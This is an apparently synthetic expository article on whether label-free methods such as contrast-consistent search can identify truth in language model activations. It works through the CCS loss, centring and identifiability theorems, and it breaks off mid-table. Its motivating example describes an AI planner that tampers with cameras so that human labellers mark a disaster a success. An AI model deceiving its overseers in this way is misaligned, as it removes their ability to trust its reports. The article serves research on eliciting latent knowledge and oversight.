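# Can consistency alone identify truth? What label-free objectives can and cannot single out in a language model

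## What it means to identify truth without labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Activations hold information that may not appear in the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention studies that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from activations, and others that recovered the state of the board in a game of Othello. Since 2022, several groups have tried to recover whether a statement is true, without using any labelled examples. These label-free methods look for a feature of the activations that behaves consistently, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values. Truth behaves this way, but so do other things, and it is not obvious that consistency can single out truth.

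The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes in activations and returns a number between 0 and 1. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe for truth, researchers usually collect statements, have people mark each one true or false, and adjust the weights until the probe's outputs match the marks.

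### Where human labels fail

People can label statements as true or false only when they are able to judge them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for text its raters like may learn to write falsehoods the raters cannot catch. Because the problem comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities, they doubt that larger models alone would fix it.

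The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" and described its core as finding a map from an AI's model of the world to a human's. In ARC's example, reproduced in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model predicts what a set of cameras will record, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model then contains information that the recording is false, but a person labelling the footage sees only happy people and marks a disaster as a success.

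*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests a label-free method that searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that breaks no simple logical rule. In one experiment, the task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out that ability. Wen and colleagues also used the method in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average did as well as a counterpart trained with production-grade human labels.

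Researchers can score the blog experiment because the bloggers had reported their own gender. In the cases that motivate the research, no such record exists. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that a label-free method may then fail without anyone noticing until the failure is catastrophic. Anyone who relies on a method in these cases needs a reason other than measured accuracy to think it has found truth, such as a proof that its objective singles out truth.

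### Contrast pairs and centring

Burns and colleagues started this line of work with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It begins with a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, which consists of a text x+ with the answer "Yes" and a text x− with the answer "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the experimenter can write both without knowing which is true.

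Some methods called "label-free" do need that knowledge. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which only someone who knows the fact can write. Vicidomini therefore separates the supervision used in three steps: building the data, finding a direction (which uses none, up to its sign), and deciding which end of the direction means true.

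CCS takes the activations at the last token, or word piece, of each text. The two vectors of a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To get rid of the difference between the words, CCS centres the activations:

φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+  and  φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

Here φ(x) is the activation vector of a text, μ+ is the mean activation vector over all the "Yes" texts, and μ− is the mean over all the "No" texts. After centring, a linear probe's weighted sums average zero over the "Yes" texts and also over the "No" texts. The probe therefore cannot give a high output to every "Yes" text and a low output to every "No" text in that dataset, because the two averages would then differ.

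The procedure makes most sense for a dataset that mixes questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. If every answer were no, every "Yes" text would be false, and subtracting the mean would remove the trace of falsehood along with that of the word "Yes". Canavan and colleagues tested such unbalanced training sets using solutions to mathematics problems. As they expected, CCS did significantly worse when every solution was correct. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data or better, which they call surprising.

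### The CCS loss

CCS then trains a probe p on the centred activations. It minimises the following loss, averaged over all contrast pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term. It is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. This rules out calling both texts true or both false, but the term is also zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence term, on the right, rules out that probe because it is zero only if one of the outputs is zero. However, it is also zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything, so it isn't enough alone. The table gives the values for some possible outputs on a single pair.

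| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0. The confidence term requires one output to be 0, and the consistency term then requires the other to be 1.

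A probe that must give the same output for every text does best at 0.4, where its loss is 0.2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a quirk of the confidence term, which measures closeness to 0 but not to 1 and so biases the probe downwards for no good reason. The paper's corrected version takes the minimum over p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), so that 0.4 and 0.6 have the same loss. The correction doesn't change which outputs have zero loss.

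The CCS loss also falls when a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model's confidence is low. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS outputs can at best show which of the two the model treats as more likely, not how confident it is.

To get an answer to a question q, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

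p̃(q) = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

The induced classifier answers yes if p̃(q) is above 0.5 and no otherwise. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give p̃(q) = (0.8 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.75, so the answer is yes.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets and reported an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot. In calibrated zero-shot, the model answers directly and the experimenter shifts the threshold until the two answers come out equally often. Both averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues had justified the method by arguing that truth has consistency properties which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", and the result made that claim worth examining.

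A low CCS loss does not guarantee high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to Meta's LLaMA 30b, using short factual sentences and their negations as the pairs. At one late layer the loss fell to 0.003, yet accuracy was only 56.8%. Across all their training runs, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score was 50%, because the scoring used whichever way of matching the two clusters to true and false gave the higher accuracy. The probe was detecting negation instead of truth, with an average output of 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. They had centred the activations by subtracting each group's mean, but this probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can use differences between the groups that remain after centring.

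### Four questions and two labellings

A labelling assigns yes (1) or no (0) to every question in a dataset. A dataset of four questions is enough to state the problem exactly. The table gives the true labelling and the opinions of Alice, a character whom Farquhar and colleagues wrote into some of their prompts. Her opinions here are invented.

| Question | Truth | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 |
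| Q2: Is 22+59=237? | 0 | 1 |
| Q3: Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 |
| Q4: Is the Sun smaller than the Earth? | 0 | 0 |

A probe that reproduces the truth outputs 1 and 0 on the pairs for Q1 and Q3, and 0 and 1 on the pairs for Q2 and Q4. A probe that reproduces Alice's opinions outputs 1 and 0 on Q1 and Q2, and 0 and 1 on Q3 and Q4. Both probes have a loss of zero, even though Alice is right about only two of the four questions, no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no feature, some probe reproduces it with zero loss.

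### Truth, belief and what an accurate probe tracks

A probe can at best recover what a model represents as true, which may differ from what is true. If a model had the sum in Q2 wrong, a perfect reading of its internal state would give 1, 1, 1, 0. The truth feature is the labelling, or the direction in activation space, that matches what the model represents as true. In the four-question example, the model has all the answers right, so this labelling also matches what is actually true.

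On harder questions it does, and it is then unclear what "the model believes" means. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model can carry information without believing it. A belief is correct only if it is true, a standard that doesn't apply to imagining, even though imagining also represents the world. Herrmann and Levinstein offer more practical conditions, under which a representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent under logical combination and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to work out what to write. CCS checks one small part of the coherence condition.

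Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the condition of use with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor predicts prices well by reversing every forecast the uncle makes. These predictions come entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate answers from a model's activations even if the model does not use those answers in its own computation.

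Accuracy also doesn't establish which property a probe tracks. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a set of probes that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained with human labels. The rebuilt probe that used last-layer activations correctly classified 82.6% of a set of scientific statements, but only 40.8% of their negations. Adding the original statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to 52.6%. The property these probes tracked usually matched truth on sentences without "not", but often failed to match it on negated ones.

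Other candidates are harder to exclude, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". On the four questions, "true and commonly believed" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the same as truth. The two differ only on questions that most people get wrong, such as whether goldfish can remember anything for longer than a few seconds. A method could therefore label a whole dataset correctly and still have found a property other than truth, one that gives the wrong answer on the next question.

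### Identifiability and its three levels

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the objective and the stated assumptions fix it. For a probe, this is a question about the set of minimisers, that is, all the probes that bring the loss to its lowest possible value. Each minimiser induces a classifier, and each classifier gives a labelling of the dataset. Truth is identifiable if every minimiser gives the true labelling. It is identifiable up to sign if every minimiser gives either the true labelling or its complete reversal, which in the example is 0, 1, 0, 1. A single minimiser that gives Alice's labelling refutes both claims, and no number of successful training runs can prove either of them. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so for linear probes one has to consider the labellings that they can give with a loss as close to zero as one likes.)

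Results elsewhere in machine learning take the same form. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the data and the network, that a representation is identifiable up to the order of its components and a positive rescaling of each. Such theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a network to place related examples close together and unrelated ones apart. Earlier work had shown that this recovers the underlying factors up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that if the training samples are not diverse enough, a distorted solution can have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one.

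For CCS, the answer depends on what we hold fixed besides the loss. If we fix only the loss, the candidates are all functions that assign two numbers to each contrast pair, and neither the language model nor its activations play a role. Farquhar and colleagues prove their theorems for this case, and they note that the probes they construct might not be expressible in practice and that training might not find them.

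Restricting the class of probes leaves fewer candidate labellings. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector and one constant, so it can produce a labelling only if some direction in activation space separates the questions labelled yes from those labelled no. If no direction did this for Alice's answers, a linear probe could not produce her labelling, even though its loss is zero. The true labelling could be excluded in the same way. Burns and colleagues name this as a limitation of CCS, which needs a direction that a probe trained with labels could also have found. They note that this requires the model to be able to evaluate the statement and to actually do so while processing the text. Which labellings remain candidates can therefore change with the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

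The training procedure then picks one probe from those that remain. Burns and colleagues started the optimiser from ten random points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues used fifty starting points and reported every result. In one of their experiments, the prompt described a character called Alice who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. On such texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers instead of the correct ones. The loss, the class of probes and the data were the same for every probe, and only the random starting values differed. The 71.2% figure from 2022 measures what training found on particular models, prompts and questions, and it could have occurred even if the loss did nothing to favour correct answers over Alice's.

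## Why any yes-or-no feature can minimise the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems in 2023. The first is that, for any labelling, some probe reproduces it with zero loss. The second extends this result to probes with a loss above zero. Both proofs need only elementary algebra.

### Zero loss for any labelling

Let h be any rule that gives each question in a dataset a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no). It could record the truth, Alice's opinions, or the result of a coin toss for each question. Now take the probe with

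p(x+) = h(q)  and  p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

for every question q. According to Theorem 1, this probe has a CCS loss of zero and induces the labelling h. To prove it, we substitute the outputs into the formulas for the two terms and for the averaged prediction.

Consistency term: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

Confidence term: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is 0

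Averaged prediction: p̃(q) = ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The loss is an average of squares, so its lowest possible value is zero. The calculation for Alice's opinions is as follows.

| Question | Alice (h) | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | p̃(q) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | ½[1 + (1 − 0)] = 1 | yes |
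| Q2: Is 22+59=237? | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | ½[1 + (1 − 0)] = 1 | yes |
| Q3: Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | ½[0 + (1 − 1)] = 0 | no |
| Q4: Is the Sun smaller than the Earth? | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | ½[0 + (1 − 1)] = 0 | no |

The calculation uses no facts about cats or Paris. A probe that answers yes whenever the question begins with "Is" labels the four questions 0, 1, 1, 1, and also has a loss of zero.

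With a sigmoid, the outputs are 1 − ε and ε instead of 1 and 0, where ε is a small positive number, so the loss is ε². The loss gets as close to zero for Alice's labelling as for the true one.

The probe in Theorem 1 combines Alice's opinion with the last word of the text. It outputs 1 if the text ends with the answer Alice would give and 0 if it ends with the other one. A probe that output only Alice's opinion would have a much higher loss. Both texts of a pair contain the same question, so it would output 1 and 1 on Q1 and Q2, and 0 and 0 on Q3 and Q4. Its loss would be 2 on each of the first two questions and 1 on each of the others. That averages 1.5, far worse than the 0.2 of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything.

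This combination is an exclusive or (XOR), a function of two yes-or-no features that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two features here are "Alice's answer is yes" and "the text ends in No". A probe for truth has the same form, with the correct answer in place of Alice's, since a text in a contrast pair is true when its last word is the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe that seems to track it may only be detecting whether two words in the text are the same.

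The consistency term excludes features that have the same value on both texts of a pair, such as the topic of the question. But taking the XOR of any excluded yes-or-no feature with the last word gives a feature with zero loss.

### The same loss for any labelling

Unlike the probe in Theorem 1, a trained probe may give outputs that are not close to 0 or 1, and its two outputs for a pair may not add up to one. Theorem 2 shows that the loss still does not favour the true labelling. For any probe p and any labelling g, there is another probe p′ that has the same loss as p and induces g.

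To build p′, Farquhar and colleagues use a version of XOR that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The result is a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1, so 0.8 ⊕ 0 = 0.8 and 0.8 ⊕ 1 = 0.2. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary XOR.

Write f(q) for the answer that the probe p induces on question q. The construction first compares this answer with the one we want:

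h(q) = f(q) ⊕ g(q)

This is 1 on the questions where the two answers differ and 0 elsewhere. The new probe is

p′(x+) = p(x+) ⊕ h(q)  and  p′(x−) = p(x−) ⊕ h(q)

p′ keeps the outputs of p on every question where p already gives the answer we want. On every other question, it replaces each of the two outputs with one minus its value.

This replacement can change the original CCS loss because of the downward bias in the confidence term. A probe that outputs the same number k for every text has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k². The derivative is 10k − 4, so the best constant guess is 0.4. Replacing every 0.4 with 0.6 doubles the loss from 0.2 to 0.4.

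Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their corrected loss, which has the symmetric confidence term

min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

The proof needs this correction because replacing each output by one minus itself leaves the same four numbers in the brackets.

The main step is the lemma that, for any labelling h, the probe p ⊕ h has the same symmetric loss as p and gives the answers f ⊕ h. We can check this one question at a time. Nothing changes if h(q) = 0, and if h(q) = 1, the terms become the following.

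Consistency term: [(1 − p(x+)) − (1 − (1 − p(x−)))]² = [1 − p(x+) − p(x−)]² = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

Confidence term: min{1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−), p(x+), p(x−)}², which is the same as before

Averaged prediction: ½[(1 − p(x+)) + p(x−)] = 1 − p̃(q)

The last step for the consistency term reverses the sign inside the bracket, which leaves the square unchanged. The averaged prediction moves to the other side of 0.5, so the answer flips. Choosing h = f ⊕ g then gives Theorem 2. The new probe's answers are f ⊕ (f ⊕ g) = g, because flipping f on exactly the questions where it differs from g turns it into g.

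The table applies the construction to an imperfect probe that answers all four questions correctly. The probe's outputs are invented, and the target g is Alice's labelling.

| Question | Outputs of p on x+, x− | Answer | Alice | Outputs of p′ on x+, x− | Answer | Symmetric loss, p and p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.9, 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.9, 0.2 | yes | 0.02 |
| Q2 | 0.3, 0.6 | no | yes | 0.7, 0.4 | yes | 0.10 |
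| Q3 | 0.8, 0.3 | yes | no | 0.2, 0.7 | no | 0.05 |
| Q4 | 0.1, 0.9 | no | no | 0.1, 0.9 | no | 0.01 |

Both probes have an average loss of 0.045, although the first is right about every question and the second is right about only half. Their losses also follow the same pattern across questions, highest on Q2 and lowest on Q4, so comparing the losses question by question would not reveal which probe is correct either.

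The published proof has a small gap. If the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, then one minus it is also 0.5, and the answer is no both before and after the change. (The proof has "at most 0.5" where the calculation gives "below 0.5".) For example, the constant guess of 0.4 has an averaged prediction of ½[0.4 + (1 − 0.4)] = 0.5, so the construction can't make it answer yes. The pair 1 − √0.2 and √0.2, about 0.553 and 0.447, has the same loss, 0.2, and does give the answer yes. An exact tie is unlikely in a trained probe.

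### Swapping the two outputs under the original loss

The theorem concerns a corrected loss, but a simpler construction shows that the downward bias in the original CCS loss does not favour the truth either. This argument is not in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from the formula that Burns and colleagues published.

Instead of replacing each output by one minus itself, exchange the two outputs within a pair, so that x+ gets the old value of p(x−) and x− gets the old value of p(x+). The consistency term is the square of p(x+) + p(x−) − 1, and a sum does not depend on the order of its parts. The confidence term is the square of the smaller output, which does not depend on the order either. The original loss is therefore exactly the same after the swap. The averaged prediction becomes

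½[p(x−) + (1 − p(x+))] = 1 − p̃(q)

and the answer flips, again except at an exact tie. Swapping the outputs on the questions where a probe's answer differs from the target, and only on those, gives the result of Theorem 2 for the original loss, with no correction needed.

The two constructions differ only when a probe is inconsistent. If the outputs for a pair add up to one, 1 − p(x+) equals p(x−), so replacing and swapping give the same result. The outputs for Q3, 0.8 and 0.3, add up to 1.1, so the results differ.

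| Outputs for Q3 | p(x+) | p(x−) | Original loss | Symmetric loss | p̃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | yes |
| Each replaced by one minus itself | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| Swapped | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |

Replacing the outputs halves the original loss in this example, so the downward bias does favour some outputs over others. However, it favours lower numbers for either text, regardless of whether the answer should be yes or no.

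### A separate flip for every question

Both constructions show that the loss has a symmetry, meaning a change to the probe that never alters the loss. The CCS loss averages one term per question, and each term depends only on the probe's two outputs for that question. A per-question flip swaps those two outputs, which changes the answer to that question. It affects only that question's term, and the swap leaves the term's value the same. We can therefore flip any set of questions without changing the loss. Flipping Q2 and Q3 turns the true labelling into Alice's, and flipping all four questions gives the complete reversal of the truth.

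Burns and colleagues noted that the loss allows a complete reversal, because it does not specify whether a p̃ above 0.5 means yes or no. In their evaluations, they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. The loss also leaves this choice open for each question separately. If an evaluator could pick the better reading for each question, every labelling would score 100%.

Changing the formula for the confidence term would not help. Suppose the loss averages the same function of p(x+) and p(x−) over all questions, and the probe can be any function. To minimise the loss, the probe must give each question a pair of outputs at which the averaged function is lowest, and the list of such pairs is the same for every question. If the list contains a pair that means yes and a pair that means no, every labelling reaches the minimum. If it contains only pairs that mean yes, the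 minimum requires answering yes to every question, and likewise for no. So when the correct answers include both yes and no, the true labelling is never the only minimiser.

This argument, which is also not from the paper, applies to the original loss, the corrected one and any other loss of this form. A loss can score one mixed labelling better than another only if something connects the questions to each other or to what they are about. Negation connects a statement only to its own opposite, whereas a rule about "A and B" would connect the answer for the combined statement to the answers for A and B.

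### Does consistency explain why CCS works?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that no argument from the construction of the loss can justify an expectation that CCS will be effective. Written out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. On several models and datasets, CCS gave correct answers more often than chance.
2. If the consistency of truth is to explain this, the loss must favour probes that give correct answers over probes that give other answers.
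3. For every probe that gives correct answers, there are probes with the same loss that give any other set of answers.
4. The loss therefore does not explain why the answers were correct, and the explanation has to include something else, such as the activations, the type of probe, the prompt or the optimiser.

One objection to the second step is that consistency may be part of the explanation without being all of it. The loss excludes features that are the same for both texts of a pair. If truth were the only yes-or-no feature that a linear probe could read from the activations in the required combination with the last word, this exclusion would be enough to find it. The loss and the activations would then explain the success together.

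Experiments that remove one term of the loss give some idea of how much each term contributes. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, using the symmetric confidence term. They used five datasets on which CCS does well, averaging 87–100% accuracy. Accuracy was still 81–100% without the consistency term, but fell to 60–70% without the confidence term.

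One would expect the opposite if the probe's accuracy came mainly from consistency. The stated purpose of the confidence term is to rule out the probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so Schouten and Bloem also tried to rule out that probe in other ways. They fixed the length of the weight vector and removed directions in which the training activations do not vary. Without the confidence term, accuracy still did not rise above 77% on any dataset.

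They explain that a linear probe can be consistent merely because the activations hardly vary along the direction it uses. Its outputs are then close to 0.5 for every text, so any two of them add up to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary more. In these datasets, such directions often separate true texts from false ones, partly because the experimenters built the pairs to differ in truth. This separation depends on the data and the model, and the confidence term is just as low for a probe that confidently reproduces Alice's opinions.

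A second comparison, with principal component analysis (PCA), supports the same conclusion. PCA finds the direction in which data vary most, and its objective has no consistency term. Yet it does nearly as well as CCS when applied to the differences between the activations of paired texts. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate, calculated from the 2022 results, that it is 97–98% as effective. The pairs still matter, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common, and exchanging the texts reverses the sign of the difference. Preparing the data this way therefore gives PCA some of the effect of the consistency term.

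### Probes that exist and probes that training finds

The third step of the argument holds for probes in general but, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, may not hold for linear probes or for the ones that training finds. In the theorems, we can change the outputs for one pair without changing the others. A linear probe uses one set of weights for the whole dataset, so adjusting them to flip Q2 will usually change its outputs on other questions too. Centring also links the questions, because it subtracts means taken over all of them. A restricted class of probes may therefore be unable to produce every set of outputs that the loss scores equally.

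Farquhar and colleagues attribute the choice among equally good probes to inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others. They say these biases could depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model, but they know of no robust argument that any of these leads to knowledge. In their experiments, linear probes learned some false labellings, such as one based on a random word added to the prompt. In 2026 Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and several other label-free methods on Llama 3.1 8B tended to follow a more prominent feature, such as political leaning, when it competed with truth.

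The theorems refute the idea that negation consistency is a special property of truth, since any yes-or-no feature of the questions has it once combined with the last word. They do not by themselves refute the 2022 claim by Burns and colleagues that few features "in a language model" pass the test, because Theorem 1 also covers labellings that no model represents, such as a list of coin tosses. That claim depends on how few yes-or-no features a model represents in a form that the probe can read.

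Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many truth-like features. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Each such set of beliefs is a labelling like Alice's. They also discuss Burns's reply that the truth-like features might be few enough to list and check one by one. In a later talk on the work, Farquhar and colleagues suggested studying a model's internal mechanisms for signs that it represents truth in a structurally different way from other features. Such a difference could separate truth from Alice's opinions even though both have a loss of zero.

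## How many false solutions there are

A dataset of n yes-or-no questions has 2ⁿ possible labellings. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, for each labelling, some probe produces it with zero loss. Without a limit on the probe, all of them therefore minimise the loss, and only one is the truth. The four-question example has 16 labellings, of which 15 contain at least one wrong answer. If we count a labelling and its complete reversal as one candidate, there are 8 candidates, of which 7 are false.

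For larger datasets, it is easier to measure these numbers in bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so it takes n bits to pick one labelling out of 2ⁿ. With 1,000 questions, the loss alone leaves all 1,000 bits undetermined, or 999 if we treat a labelling and its opposite as the same.

CCS trains a linear probe, and this restriction could leave far fewer false labellings.

### What centring excludes

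A linear probe computes p(x) = σ(w·φ̃(x) + b), where w is the vector of weights, b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid. For question i, write sᵢ for the weighted sum w·φ̃(xᵢ+) and tᵢ for w·φ̃(xᵢ−). Because the centred activations of each group of texts add up to zero, so do these sums, whatever the weights are:

s₁ + … + sₙ = 0  and  t₁ + … + tₙ = 0

Suppose the 2n centred activation vectors obey no other linear relation. They then span 2n − 2 dimensions, so the activation space must have at least that many. For any numbers sᵢ and tᵢ that satisfy the two equations, there are then weights that make the sums equal to those numbers.

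Now take any labelling with k yes answers, where k is at least 1 and at most n − 1. Set b = 0, choose a positive number c, and let

sᵢ = c/k if the answer is yes,  sᵢ = −c/(n − k) if it is no,  and tᵢ = −sᵢ

The k positive values add up to c and the n − k negative ones to −c, so both equations hold. As c grows, the outputs approach 1 and 0 on every pair labelled yes, and 0 and 1 on every pair labelled no. The loss therefore approaches zero whether the labels are the correct answers, Alice's opinions or a list of coin tosses.

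The construction fails only when every answer is "Yes" or every answer is "No". Centring excludes these two labellings, because the weighted sums would need a different average on the "Yes" texts than on the "No" texts. So 2ⁿ − 2 labellings remain, which is 14 in the four-question example if the activations have at least six dimensions.

Language models often have enough dimensions for this. Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) reports experiments on the question-answering model UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. UnifiedQA's activation vectors have 1,024 entries, enough for the construction with up to 513 questions. GPT-J's have 4,096, enough for up to 2,049 questions. The activations could still obey some further relation, but an exact one would be a coincidence.

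If almost any labelling can bring the training loss close to zero, a low training loss is weak evidence that a probe has found anything consistent. Roger measured the loss on questions the probe had not been trained on and found that it was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. The probes often classified both texts in a new pair as true, or both as false. Their answers were still mostly correct, because they usually gave the true text a higher probability than the false one.

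Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied that he sees CCS as a clustering method and cares mostly about accuracy. Since the method needs no labels, researchers can always add the questions they want answered to the training data. But the construction applies in this situation, because a linear probe with enough dimensions can reach a loss near zero on the training questions with almost any set of answers.

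### Datasets where nearly every answer is yes

Centring excludes only two of the 2ⁿ labellings, which hardly matters unless one of them is correct. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) give the example of asking whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic to humanity, where the answer is hopefully almost always no.

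If just one answer differs from the rest, the true labelling becomes reachable again, but only with very uneven values. With 99 yes answers and one no, the "Yes" text of the question answered no must lie 99 times as far from zero as the average of the others. A model has no reason to represent truth this way. Suppose instead that true texts have the value +1 along some direction and false texts −1, and that a share r of the answers is yes. The mean over the "Yes" texts is then r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. Subtracting it leaves 2(1 − r) for the true "Yes" texts and −2r for the false ones.

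| Share of yes answers | True "Yes" texts after centring | False "Yes" texts after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 100% | 0 | (none) |

The "No" texts have the same values with the signs reversed. At 90%, questions whose answer is yes keep only a fifth of their original distance from zero, so a little random variation is enough to push some of them to the wrong side. Even a probe that uses exactly the right direction will then get those questions wrong.

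Angsten and Hays tested this by leaving out some of the questions with one of the two answers. Accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDb film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. They found the method surprisingly robust on some datasets. They also point out that an experimenter needs labels to make sure a dataset is balanced, which undermines the claim that CCS uses none.

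The calculation treats yes and no alike, so it does not explain why Canavan and colleagues saw a clear decline when every solution in the training set was correct but none when every solution was incorrect.

### More questions than dimensions

With more questions than dimensions, the activations obey further linear relations and a linear probe can no longer give every labelling. To count the ones it can give, we first simplify the rule for its answers. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is greater than p(x−). Because the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when sᵢ is greater than tᵢ, that is, when

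w·Δᵢ > 0,  where Δᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ+) − φ̃(xᵢ−)

The constant b has dropped out. Each question is represented by a single vector, the difference between the activations of its two texts, and the weights define a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the origin. Questions on one side get the answer yes, and those on the other get no.

Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out in 1965 how many labellings such a boundary can produce. His theorem assumes that the vectors are in general position, meaning that in d dimensions any d of them are linearly independent. In the form given in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), the number of labellings of n vectors is

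C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

where "m choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of m.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) goes through Cover's proof, which adds the vectors one at a time. Take a labelling of the first n vectors. If some boundary that produces it can also pass exactly through the new vector, tilting that boundary slightly puts the new vector on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the labelling extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given vector uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings double. This gives

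C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and repeating the step from a single vector, which has two labellings, leads to the formula.

For four questions, the formula gives 2 labellings in one dimension, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 in two, and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 in three. Centred differences sum to zero, so four of them span at most three dimensions. The maximum is therefore 14, which matches the 2ⁿ − 2 found above.

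With 5,000 questions and 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 2³⁶⁰⁰ labellings. Restricting the probe therefore reduces the uncertainty about the labelling from 5,000 bits to about 3,600. The next table varies the number of questions while keeping 1,000 dimensions.

| Questions | Bits open without a limit on the probe | Bits open for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
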